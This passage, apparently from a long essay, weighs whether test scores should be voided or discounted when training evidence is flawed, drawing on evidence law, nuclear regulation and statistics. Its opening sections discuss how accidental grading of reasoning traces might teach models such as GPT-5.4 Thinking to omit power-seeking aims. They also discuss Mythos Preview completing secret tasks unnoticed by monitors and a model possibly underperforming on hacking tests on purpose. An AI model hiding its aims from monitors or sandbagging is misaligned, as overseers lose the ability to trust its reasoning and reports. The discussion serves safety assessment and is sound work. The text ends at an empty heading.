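The review's main doubt concerns rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned an aim of gaining power in 0.1% of the attempts graded by the faulty grader, and the grader penalized only those attempts. Since the faulty grader was used in 1.5% of all attempts, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over a very long training run, these penalties might teach the model not to mention the aim. The monitorability score could stay the same, because the model would still write openly about everything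 else.

OpenAI's comparison of graders can't rule this out. Graders that saw the traces agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the traces agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. Redwood Research thinks the two graders without the traces might disagree 3% of the time, which could hide a 1% effect from seeing the traces.

Whether such a small effect matters depends on the amount of training. Redwood Research says the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the traces changed the score in 1% of the affected attempts, that would still amount to as many as 1.5 billion tokens, plausibly more than in almost any published research on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability.

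OpenAI had tried to answer this question with experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, and the pressure still didn't change the properties it targeted, such as how confident the traces sounded. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, but suspects that rare statements about a model's aims could respond at a different rate. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with such statements.

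Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduce a framework that may help with calculating which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. They have tested it on several training set-ups. To settle the doubt about OpenAI's models, a developer would have to apply it to traces and to a trait that may appear only once in thousands of attempts.

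OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought its scenario of suppressed aims was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. They added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing their post, but Redwood says the post would still be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence selectively. Under a dependency rule, an assessor can't accept undisclosed reasons as upstream evidence.

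The suspected damage also affects some claims more than others. If the model learned to stop mentioning an aim, its traces might still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. The traces could support the claim that a monitor would catch the action, but not the claim that the model has no such aim. Voiding all the trace evidence would discard useful warnings, but keeping all of it would make the developer too confident about the model's intentions.

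### Anthropic discounted its evidence

Anthropic kept the evidence from traces but gave it limited weight, and not only because of the technical error. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. Its safety argument relies on the narrower claim that if a subject doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

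One test supports part of this. Anthropic replaced the model's traces on maths problems with paraphrases, and the model solved the problems just as well. If the exact wording had carried a hidden code, paraphrasing should have destroyed it and made the answers worse. The test measures whether the answers are right, so it doesn't depend on the trace being truthful. But it covers only maths, and a model could still leave something out of a trace written in plain language.

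Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. On one benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On another, it did about as well as Opus. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview may be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling its traces, but that this ability is still low. Anthropic has moderate confidence that its monitoring will be reliable in most situations.

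These results don't isolate the effect of the error. Opus 4.6 is a poor baseline because its training had the same error, so a similar score could mean that the error harmed neither model or that it harmed both. The rise to 3.8% could come from the error or from greater ability. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error.

The discount shows in how Anthropic weighs its safeguards against the risk that the model might deliberately do poor safety research. Anthropic rates monitoring, which includes reading the traces, as a weak protection against this risk. It gives moderate weight to the model's behaviour in audits and in real work at the company. An assessor can also check what a model does to files and permissions in real work without trusting its traces.

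Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI withdrew its evidence. Under Srivastava's proposal, a claim returns to unresolved when its supporting evidence becomes invalid, but Anthropic was uncertain of its fault's effect and OpenAI had measured none. Google had less to decide because its faulty run produced no released model.

### When a new test can restore a score

A retest can help only if the fault couldn't also have produced its good result. An assessor who reads another 10,000 traces from the finished model and finds nothing alarming has a larger sample, but the model may have learned to leave the alarming parts out of all of them. The source of the right answer has to lie outside the traces:

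| Retest | Source of the right answer | What a good result can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Search more traces from the finished model | The traces themselves | Very little |
| See whether a monitor can spot cheating on impossible tasks | Whether the code passes | Trust that traces reveal this kind of cheating |
| Retrain without the fault and compare monitorability | The same independent tests, run on both models | Trust that the fault did not change what those tests measure |
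| Examine the model's internals | Signals inside the model | Separate evidence about what it leaves unsaid |

For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI's retraining tested the dependency directly. Retraining is limited as a remedy because the score covers only some kinds of behaviour, and because two runs with the same training can differ by chance, as the 50 image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues did. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had only a comparison between earlier and later stages of the same run, and other parts of the training were also changing the model during that run.

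Internal signals can reveal things that traces leave out. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. This doesn't show that the training error caused the omission, and assessors also need evidence that the tools interpret internal signals correctly.

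Traces from before the damage can still be useful. If 0.1% of traces from the start of the affected stage mentioned power-seeking aims, a random sample of 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one such trace. A developer can't run this check if it has deleted its early traces. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that OpenAI staff, or AI models looking for anomalies, have already read enough traces to rule out a rate that high.

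But even early traces may carry the effects of older training. Anthropic began training Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Retraining from the same transcripts removes the new error but not any effects inherited from those older models.

Redwood Research thinks this inheritance could plausibly matter more than a tiny amount of accidental grading. Rewards for polite, harmless answers could too, and they can change the traces even if the reward program never sees them. A gate that checks only whether the reward program saw the traces could therefore accept traces that are unreliable for other reasons.

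## Should missing evidence void a score or only reduce its weight?

Anthropic discounted its models' reasoning traces after a training error, whereas a strict dependency rule would have voided them until someone showed that the error had done no harm. Lawyers have long disagreed about a similar choice, whether a judge should keep doubtful evidence from a jury or let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

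### Conditional relevance in court

Suppose a lawyer wants to prove that a landlord knew a stair was broken, using a remark a tenant made in a hallway. The remark doesn't prove this unless the landlord heard it. Under Rule 104(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the lawyer must also offer enough proof for a jury to find that he probably did, although the judge may let that proof come later. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could reach that conclusion. If it could, the jury hears the remark and decides for itself whether the landlord heard it. Otherwise, the judge withdraws the remark.

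Lawyers call this conditional relevance. For the pedestrian detector, the 97% corresponds to the remark, and sound training corresponds to the landlord's hearing it.

In 1980 the law professor Vaughn Ball called conditional relevance a myth. Under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters even slightly more or less probable, and a remark that the landlord had a 30% chance of hearing does that. Allen, who extended Ball's argument, writes in *Kotzen, Conditional Relevancy, and the Difficulties of Cross-Disciplinary Dialogue* (2024) that Ball showed the condition would matter only if its probability were zero.

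Ball's argument favours discounting the score over voiding it. In the earlier example with invented figures, a pass raises the probability that the detector is adequate from 0.50 to 0.736 if training was 70% likely to be sound, and voiding the pass would discard that information.

The loss can be larger with several pieces of evidence. Nance (1990), in *Conditional Relevance Reinterpreted*, imagines a hundred remarks, each made independently. If the landlord had a 3% chance of hearing each one, there is a 95% chance that he heard at least one. But a judge who admitted only the remarks that the landlord had probably heard would exclude all hundred.

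Each additional test score from the same model adds less evidence than an independent score would, because the scores share a training run. If two tests each had a separate 30% chance of a leak, passing both would raise the belief in adequacy to 0.886. If a single leak would have exposed both tests, two passes raise it only to 0.783, and getting above 0.85 takes ten passes. A developer who reports ten good benchmark scores and no training record therefore has much less evidence than ten independent scores would provide.

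Nance also points out that almost any fact could become a condition. The detector's score would be worthless if someone had swapped the test labels or typed in the wrong number. A rule that required proof of every such fact would void every score, so a dependency rule has to specify the conditions it covers.

Kotzen (2023) argues in *Conditional Relevance and Conditional Admissibility* that Ball was wrong, because some evidence is irrelevant by itself. Suppose the police learn that a killer was right-handed but don't know which hand the defendant uses. About nine in ten people are right-handed, so a right-handed killer is equally likely whether or not the defendant is guilty. The finding becomes relevant only once someone establishes the defendant's handedness.

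Likewise, a fingerprint of the tested model's weights has no value as evidence until the assessor can compare it with the fingerprint of the trained weights. A test score usually has some value on its own, so Kotzen's example is a weaker reason to void it. Kotzen and Allen also agree that Rule 104(b) is flawed and that linked facts shouldn't have to meet a different standard from other evidence.

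### Exclusion as pressure

Nance accepts most of the criticism but defends many of the court decisions for another reason. Parties to a trial should present the best evidence reasonably available, and excluding weaker evidence pushes them to do so.

Suppose a party offers a copy of a contract and keeps the original at home. Nance (1991), in *Missing Evidence*, argues that a trial with the copy should be compared with one at which the party produces the original, not with one that has neither document, which would make excluding the copy look foolish. Friedman, in *Refining Conditional Probative Value*, finds this the most interesting part of Nance's theory because it means that a court might exclude evidence that would have helped it.

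A 1982 Florida case, *G.E.G. v. State*, is an extreme example. A chemist testified that a substance was an illegal drug, and the substance was in the courtroom throughout the trial, but the prosecution never formally put it into evidence. The Florida Supreme Court held that prosecutors must introduce the substance if it is available and the defence insists. The defendant still lost for failing to object in time. A later Florida court declined to extend the rule to an alleged razor blade that the police had never recovered.

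Nance describes rules of this type as "present or excuse". A party must either produce the better evidence or give an acceptable reason for not having it. Compliance is rarely burdensome, and courts often excuse a party when it would be. Excluding one item is also milder than dismissing the case, since the party can still win with other evidence or produce the missing item before the trial ends.

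The detector's supplier would have to hand over its training log, if it has one, or lose credit for the 97% score. If a fire destroyed the log, the assessor might accept that excuse and give the score less weight instead of voiding it. The fire removes the suspicion that the supplier is hiding a leak, although it doesn't make a leak any less likely.

A missing training log can greatly reduce the chance that a supplier trained soundly. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 suppliers trained soundly and 300 had a leak. Handing over the log takes little effort, so 630 of the sound suppliers do it, while all 300 with a leak withhold it. Only 70 of the 370 suppliers that withhold the log, or 19%, trained soundly. A pass from one of them raises an assessor's belief in adequacy only from 0.50 to 0.56, so reducing the score's weight correctly has almost the same effect as voiding it.

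Now suppose that records are so expensive to produce that only 140 of the 700 sound suppliers provide them. Of the 860 suppliers that provide none, 65% trained soundly, and a passing score raises the probability that such a supplier did so to 0.71. Voiding the score would discard useful evidence and mostly punish suppliers that trained soundly.

This calculation assumes that developers know whether their training was sound. Anthropic's error lasted through at least three models before the company found it, so a developer may hand over a record without knowing that it reveals a fault. Withholding a record is then weaker evidence of unsound training, but access to the record is more useful because an outsider may notice what the developer missed.

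### A gate can be a discount with a threshold

For a single decision, voiding and discounting can give the same answer. Let *s* be the assessor's belief, before seeing the score, that training was sound. In the earlier example, an adequate detector passes with probability 0.95 and an inadequate one with probability 0.10*s* + 0.90(1 − *s*), where 0.90 is its chance of passing after a leak. With even odds of adequacy at the start, the belief in adequacy after a pass is

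0.95 / (1.85 − 0.8*s*)

If the car maker accepts a detector only when this belief is at least 0.85, *s* must be at least about 0.92. An assessor can therefore ignore every pass unless sound training is at least 92% likely, and will reach the same decisions as a colleague who carefully discounts each one. The required figure rises quickly as the car maker becomes more demanding:

| Belief in adequacy needed for acceptance | How likely sound training must be |
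|---|---|
| 0.75 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 83% |
| 0.85 | 92% |
| 0.90 | 99% |

If the required belief is above 0.905, no training record is good enough, because one pass can't raise the belief that far even if training was certain to be sound. The car maker would need a harder test or a second test.

The 92% is the assessor's confidence in the training before seeing the score. A pass is evidence of a leak, so that confidence should then fall to 86%. Judging the record first avoids this adjustment and keeps a good score from making the assessor more lenient about gaps in the log.

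The threshold also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If a leak raised an inadequate detector's chance of passing to 0.30 instead of 0.90, sound training would need to be just 66% likely. If the detector had been 70% likely to be adequate before the test, the threshold would be 64%.

The two methods can lead to different decisions when there is other evidence. Suppose sound training is 90% likely, so a pass raises the belief in adequacy to 0.84, just short of the 0.85 needed for acceptance. A small road trial then goes well, a result 1.5 times as likely from an adequate detector as from an inadequate one. With the discounted score, the trial raises the belief to 0.89 and the car maker accepts the detector. With the score void, the assessor starts from 0.50 and the trial raises the belief to only 0.60.

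Nance illustrates the same objection with the hundred remarks. In *Conditional Probative Value*, Friedman (1994) proposes redrafting Rule 104(b) to deal with such problems. The redraft keeps the idea that the value of one piece of evidence can depend on another, but drops the traditional rule's rigid lines.

### Bad scores should usually stand

Even if we were certain that training was unsound, a fail would lower belief in adequacy from 0.50 to 0.33, while a pass would raise it only to 0.51.

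Uncertainty about the training weakens the evidence from a fail even less. If sound training is 70% likely, a fail is about 13 times as likely from an inadequate detector as from an adequate one, and the probability that the detector is adequate drops to 7%. The fail also raises the probability that training was sound from 70% to 94%, since a leak would probably have produced a pass.

There is also a practical reason to let bad scores stand when a log is missing. If a missing log voided bad scores as well as good ones, a supplier whose detector had just failed could erase the failure by withholding the log.

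Sometimes a low score is the favorable one. For example, a developer might cite low scores on hacking tasks as evidence that a model can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Those low scores need a training record, because training might have taught the model to do badly on purpose. A high score would count against the developer's claim and should normally remain valid without a training record.

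Some faults justify voiding a bad result. If the tester ran the wrong version of the detector, neither a pass nor a fail applies to the right one. A broken test can also fail good models, as happened with many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. But someone should have to show that a specific fault like these occurred before a fail is voided, and a missing training log doesn't show that.

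### Making up for a weak record

British nuclear regulation does not rely on voiding a result or simply discounting it when the development evidence has gaps. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, covers systems such as the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. It sets out two kinds of evidence to look for, called legs. The first, production excellence, means that the developers followed good practice from the specification to the finished system. The second, independent confidence building, means that people with no ties to the supplier examine and test the final product, preferably with different methods.

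Without a robust justification, the operator should generally claim no better than about three failures in ten demands on the system. The two legs can justify a stronger claim, up to about one failure in 10,000 demands, which ONR thinks is the best anyone can currently claim for a single computer-based system. A gap in the evidence can therefore limit how much reliability the operator may claim.

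Supporting the strongest claim, a failure rate of one in 10,000, with 99% confidence takes around 46,000 tests without a failure. Even then, ONR expects evidence of good production. It doesn't say that the tests are void without that evidence, but an inspector who followed its guide wouldn't accept the claim on the tests alone.

If the production process has a weakness, the operator should compensate with activities that target it. These can't simply double as the independent check. For example, if the operator analyses the code with one tool, the independent team might use another. ONR may ask less of one leg if the other is stronger, but "both legs need to be sound".

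Under the guide, a test result can also reopen the review of the production evidence. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere in the production process, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

These rules are for conventional software. In its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, the British safety consultancy Adelard says the rules for AI should align with the same two legs, but considers AI standards too immature to provide a solid foundation. ONR is also revising the principles behind its guide. The final version should appear in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

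Compensation would work well for the detector if the only worry were a leak. Suppose the assessor tests it on images taken after training ended, and an adequate detector is 9.5 times as likely to pass as an inadequate one, whether or not the old images leaked. A pass raises the belief in adequacy to 0.905 if the original score is void and to 0.964 if the assessor discounts it. Both exceed 0.85, so it hardly matters which rule the car maker uses. But the extra test has to address the actual gap, so if the training data had no winter images, testing on more photographs taken in July won't help.

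### When two arguments share a doubt

A second line of argument, or "leg", is less useful if the same mistake can undermine both legs. In 2003 Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood used probability to study safety arguments with two legs. They compared these arguments to safety systems with a backup, where a single fault can sometimes disable both systems.

Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a claim. If the mistakes are independent, both legs go wrong together 1% of the time. If half of each leg's risk comes from a shared assumption, that rises to about 5.3%. For example, the detector's developers and its independent testers might both use a definition of "pedestrian" that leaves out people in wheelchairs. The training records and test scores could then both be excellent without covering those people.

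Littlewood and Wright's finding that more favourable evidence can lower confidence is harder to accept intuitively. The detector can illustrate it. It has passed its first test, so the belief in adequacy is 0.736. The supplier then reports that it also found every pedestrian in 50 very foggy images from the same collection. The invented chances of doing this are:

| Training | Adequate detector | Inadequate detector |
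|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 2% |
| Test images leaked | 90% | 80% |

In both rows, an adequate detector is more likely than an inadequate one to get this result, so an assessor who was certain which row applied should become more confident in the detector. An assessor who isn't certain should instead lower their belief in its adequacy from 0.736 to 0.60. Because the result is much more likely after a leak, the chance that the training was sound falls from 57% to 13%, which lowers the belief in adequacy by more than the good result raises it.

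A supplier therefore can't be sure of compensating for a missing record by adding more impressive scores on images that may also have leaked.

### Can anyone estimate the discount?

These calculations use invented probabilities, and an assessor who discounts real scores needs real ones. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. It had seven components, and for 95% confidence in the whole they needed about 99.3% in each. With 95% in each component, multiplying gives only 70% for the whole. They think it would be very hard to justify such high figures, particularly for judgements about the future. (The calculation assumes that every component must hold and that their chances of failure are independent. Several separate arguments for the same claim might do better.)

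The method asked language models to play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This makes the process easier to reproduce, but the simulated panel can give the same wrong estimate every time.

Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, suggest several reasons why engineers rarely use numerical methods to assess confidence. It is hard to explain why 0.93 should be enough when 0.92 isn't, and a manager may misread 0.93 as a 7% chance that the system will fail. Experts can assign different numbers to the same evidence. One established method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and at least three for each step, which is a lot of work in a large safety case. Little experimental evidence shows that such methods give trustworthy results.

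Diemert and Weber's alternative, a small programming language called Certus, lets engineers describe confidence in words such as "low" and "very high" and write rules for combining these ratings. The result still depends on the rule. Suppose confidence in the detector's score is very high and confidence in its training record is very low. A built-in rule that averages the two gives medium confidence in the claim. Another rule, which they use as an example, gives very low confidence whenever either input is very low, so it works much like a gate.

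Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer words to numbers in most cases, but recommend thinking about the evidence in the way a formula would. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the chance *a* of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the chance *b* of seeing it if the claim is false:

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

For a pass in the detector example, this gives 0.81 if training was sound, 0.47 if sound training is 70% likely and 0.03 if the images leaked. An assessor who couldn't defend these exact numbers might still be able to classify the three passes as strong, moderate and nearly worthless evidence.

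If missing evidence voids a score, somebody still has to decide how good the training record must be, but the assessor doesn't have to estimate how much a suspected fault inflated the score. That is an advantage when the possible estimates vary widely. For example, if a leak could raise an inadequate detector's chance of passing to anything from 0.30 to 0.90, then after a pass with a known leak, the probability that the detector is adequate could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.76.

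### Choosing between them

Discounting is better when the assessor can estimate the effect of the gap, as MLPerf does when it scales a training time. It is also better when nobody can produce the missing record. Suppose the supplier of a detector already fitted to thousands of cars has gone bankrupt and its logs are gone. Voiding the old score won't bring them back, and the car maker needs the best available estimate to decide whether to recall the cars. (A voiding rule might still encourage other suppliers to keep their logs.)

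Voiding a score is most justified when the supplier could easily provide the record and has something to gain from hiding it. Under a fixed discount that counted every pass without a log as 0.736, a supplier that knew about a leak would score higher by withholding the log than by handing it over and receiving 0.514. Voiding the pass removes that advantage and places little burden on honest suppliers, who can show their logs.

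For advanced language models, these considerations conflict. Developers have strong commercial reasons to present good scores, and outsiders usually can't estimate how much a training fault has inflated them, which favours voiding. But the records are enormous and often secret, which makes them hard to produce. Nance's "present or excuse" structure suggests a compromise in which a good score is void by default, but an assessor may discount it instead if the developer has an acceptable reason for the missing evidence. Secrecy alone would be a weak excuse for a developer that already lets outside evaluators see confidential training records.

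## How do dependency rules fail?

Whether a rule voids a score or lets an assessor discount it, somebody has to judge the training evidence. They can mistakenly accept unsound training or reject sound training, and developers will adapt to whatever the rule checks.

### A weak gate

Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 suppliers trained soundly, and that the gate catches only 30% of unsound runs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. It lets through 665 of the 700 sound suppliers and 210 of the other 300, so passing it raises the probability that a supplier trained soundly from 0.70 to just 0.76.

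If a detector then passes the main test, the probability that it is adequate is 0.765, only slightly higher than the 0.736 it would have been without the gate. But a reader who takes the gate as proof of sound training will assume 0.905 and expect about one in ten accepted detectors to be inadequate, when nearly one in four is. Without the gate, the same reader might have stayed suspicious.

The gate would have to catch about 80% of unsound runs to raise the belief to the 0.85 that the car maker wanted, and some available checks may fall well short of this. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested methods for detecting benchmark questions in training data. The researchers deliberately trained models on such questions, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Every detection method became less accurate on every benchmark after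 at most 156 steps of reinforcement learning, although the models had not forgotten the questions. Leading models go through far more steps. A gate's catch rate therefore has to be measured on models trained in the same way as those the gate will be used on.

### When the check distorts the result

Economists have studied a similar dependency rule in detail. To estimate a policy's effect on wages, they often compare wage changes in places that adopted the policy with wage changes in places that didn't. This assumes that wages in both groups would have moved in parallel without the policy, so researchers check whether they did before it began.

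In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) examined 12 published papers that relied on this kind of check. None discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out. For each paper, Roth calculated a steady difference in trends that the check would miss half the time. In the worst case, the resulting error was larger than the effect the paper reported, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

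Passing the check can also make the error larger. Suppose a policy does nothing, but wages in the places that adopted it were already rising $2 a year faster than wages elsewhere. The wage gap is $0 two years before the policy takes effect, $2 one year before and $4 when it takes effect. By chance, the survey one year before wrongly measures the gap as $0, so wages seem to have moved in parallel before the policy and the study passes. The same survey error makes the policy appear to have raised wages by $4, whereas accurate surveys would have shown an increase of $2.

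In Roth's simulations, passing the check increased the error by up to 48% for a policy's average effect and up to 103% for its effect in the first period. A journal that publishes only studies that pass could therefore publish more or less accurate results than one with no check. Suppose 30% of studies have a hidden trend, and the check misses half of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The share of published studies with a hidden trend falls from 30% to 18%. The average error across published work then falls by about 9% if the error in each of those studies grows by 48%, but rises by about 24% if it grows by 103%.

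Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, found a related problem with the *t* test, which compares the averages of two groups and assumes the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They repeatedly drew two groups of 30 values from the same heavily skewed distribution, so any difference the test detected was a false alarm. Without a preliminary check, false alarms occurred 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Among samples that passed a normality check, the rate was between 10.8% and 17.0%, and it was highest with the strictest check. The check only selected unusual samples that looked normal, even though the distribution they came from was still skewed.

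The procedure as a whole still gave false alarms about 5% of the time, because most skewed samples failed the check and went to a test that doesn't assume normality. Rochon and colleagues therefore think the preliminary check does little harm in practice. The high rates apply to someone who keeps drawing samples until a pair passes, which they consider unlikely. This is more likely with a dependency rule, because a developer whose score is void has a reason to retrain until a run passes.

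These findings only partly carry over to training checks. In Roth's formula, the extra error disappears if chance errors in the check are unrelated to chance errors in the main result. If a gate uses the training log and the score comes from new images, passing the gate shouldn't distort the score in this way. It could if developers use the same measurements to decide that training has converged and to report the model's performance.

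Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997), in *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics*, analysed this problem in MCMC, a method that estimates averages from a long sequence of random draws. Users wait for the sequence to settle before they trust it. A simple rule is to wait until two successive batches of draws have almost the same average, then report that average. Suppose the draws follow an exponential distribution (most are small and a few are large) with a true average of 1, and each batch contains ten draws. By their formula, the rule reports 0.95 on average, even if the sequence had converged from the start, because batch averages cluster slightly below 1 and two batches are most likely to agree there.

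A supplier could introduce a similar error by stopping training when two successive validation scores agree and then reporting the second. Cowles and colleagues recommend using trial runs to decide how many draws to discard, then making the estimate from a fresh run. Scoring the detector on separate images, as Ashmore and colleagues require, would avoid the error in the same way.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, argue that economists should keep the pre-test but change how they use it. Researchers would set the largest acceptable difference in trends beforehand and void any result for which the difference exceeds that limit. They would discount the remaining results by widening the confidence intervals to allow for the difference they find. Mikhaeil and Harshaw tried this on a Vietnamese reform that abolished district councils in some provinces. The difference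 was within the limit for two outcomes, and they reported an interval for each. It was too large for the third, the presence of agricultural centres, so they did not report an estimate.

### Trying until the gate opens

A gate that catches most unsound runs can still fail when a developer makes repeated attempts. If it catches 90% of them, and a developer makes five independent attempts at unsound training, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

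Suppose again that training has a 70% chance of being sound and that a sound run has a 5% chance of being rejected. A pass on a single attempt then raises the probability of sound training to 0.96. If every supplier can try five times without disclosing it, a pass raises the probability only to 0.85. The car maker in the earlier example needed about 0.92, so it could allow two attempts but not three.

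Real attempts usually aren't independent. If a supplier retrains with the same leaked images and a new random seed, the gate will probably give the same result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates that choosing the best of 27 related models can inflate a leaderboard score as much as choosing from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the models are. If 27 attempts at this gate were also equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, unsound training would have a 41% to 86% chance of passing at least once.

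Yang and Chen chose 27 because Meta had privately tested that many models on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found. Users of the site compare answers from two anonymous models. Some companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. To measure the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the site's operators. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. They recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

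Drug manufacturers face the same temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls retesting until something passes "testing into compliance". Companies should set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result. Averaging the results can also hide a failure. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the stated amount, and the first test gives 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average is acceptable, but the FDA notes that the retests tend to confirm the original failure.

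### Improving the record instead of the training

Once a score depends on a record, developers have a reason to make that record look good. They could lower the learning rate to flatten the loss curve, or leave an embarrassing dataset off the list. Nobody has measured how often AI developers do this, but there is evidence from economics.

*Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process* (Snyder and Zhuo, 2023) covers nearly 30,000 checks that economists published alongside their main results. Some came from randomised trials, where a check compares the groups before the experiment starts. If people are assigned to groups fairly, 15% of these checks should by chance give a p-value (a measure of how surprising the difference is) below 0.15. The published papers contained fewer. Snyder and Zhuo estimate that about a third of these low values were missing, because researchers had adjusted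 or omitted a check or because the paper was never published.

The checks that remained therefore made the published trials look more carefully balanced than trials are. A rule that requires training records would have the same weakness if developers decided which runs to document. An assessor can reduce this weakness by having developers register each run before it starts, and by waiting until they can no longer change the record before choosing which parts to inspect.

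A dependency rule can fail because a complete training record can still describe bad training. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes a scoring system for how much researchers disclose about their evaluations. It acknowledges that a paper could get full marks and still rest on a contaminated training set. If a rule only counts completed fields, developers can pass it by filling in forms, even when the training was unsound.

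### Using the same test twice

Suppose the detector's supplier scores the detector on its 2,000 test images every day, stops training when the score levels off at 97%, and submits the curve as evidence of convergence. It then submits the 97% as the test result, so the car maker's two pieces of evidence are the same measurement. The gate can't detect that the supplier has fitted the detector to those images, because the fitting produced the curve.

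Reusing a test can make its scores misleading, as machine learning contests show. Entrants see their scores on public examples while they work, and the organisers keep a private set for the final ranking. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a contest to measure muscles in ultrasound images, where lower scores were better. All the listed entries did worse on the private images, one of them only barely. Harder images could explain part of this. But one entry differed from another mainly in stretching every length estimate by 3% and adding 0.1 millimetres to every thickness, and it scored 1.9% better than the other on the public images but 5.8% worse on the private ones.

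A reused test can also lead developers to reject their best model. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that one entrant's best model scored 0.860 on a contest's private questions but only 0.844 on the public ones. Other models scored up to 0.856 on the public questions, so anyone who chose by public score would have rejected the best model.

Developers can fit a model to a test without seeing its exact questions. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in training from zero to 70%, the win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Because keeping the test questions secret is not always enough, the assessor also needs to know whether the developers trained on questions from the same source, and ideally should have a test from a different source.

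### Evidence that is out of date

A training record and a test score describe a particular set of weights. If the supplier fine-tunes the detector, training it further on new examples, both may still be accurate for the old version, but neither fully describes the new one. The evidence can also become outdated if the weights stay the same but the car maker starts selling in another country.

| Change | What remains useful | What needs new evidence |
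|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on night images | The record of the original training | The new images and training, and the test score |
| Compression to fit a smaller chip | The training record | The performance of the compressed version |
| Sale in a snowier country | The score for the original roads | Whether the training data suit the new roads, and performance there |

Buyers may not know that a model has changed. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model listed on Chatbot Arena was the version available to the public. A company can also replace a model that customers use over the internet while keeping its name. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* concedes that outsiders can't solve this problem. The company would have to let an assessor check the fingerprint of the version in use.

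Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording doubts about a safety case. It includes the version in which someone found the problem, the conditions in which it applies, what was done about it and what should trigger another review. In one example, a safety case claims that a small drone can fly in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes would undermine that claim. If the operator later wants to fly higher, the form would show that an earlier decision to accept the risk should be reviewed. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues have tried the forms on two cases but haven't tested whether they help other engineers.

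### Voiding too much

Adding requirements to make a gate safer can also make it reject more sound runs. If a gate has 20 independent checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of sound runs, 64% of soundly trained models will fail at least one. Voiding all their scores would discard much good evidence, including any warnings if the rule makes no exception for bad results.

Academic journals may already make this mistake. An earlier version of Snyder and Zhuo's research, *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process* (2018), estimated that only one in ten of the unfavourable checks missing from randomised trials pointed to a real fault. The rest were bad luck. (The 2023 version gives a range of possible values instead of this estimate.)

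Strict record-keeping rules can also favour a supplier with a worse product. Suppose a large company has perfect logs and its detector finds 93% of pedestrians. A smaller rival has lost its logs, but its detector finds 97% in an independent test on new images. If the missing logs void the rival's scores, a car maker has to choose the worse detector. The large company can spread the cost of record-keeping over many products, so it has a reason to lobby for stricter rules.

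A rule that voids every score without public training data would void nearly all the scores of the leading language models. Buyers would still use the models, but would have to choose them by reputation or price. Letting an assessor inspect the data confidentially avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't help if the developer built on someone else's model and never had the original records. A new test may then be the only option.

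The FDA's guidance for laboratories is narrower. If a reference sample shows that an instrument has malfunctioned, analysts should discard the data from the suspect period and find the cause before deciding whether to use earlier data. Gohar and colleagues similarly want each doubt tied to the affected part of the system, partly so that engineers don't assume that one failure affects the rest of the system.

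### Designing a better gate

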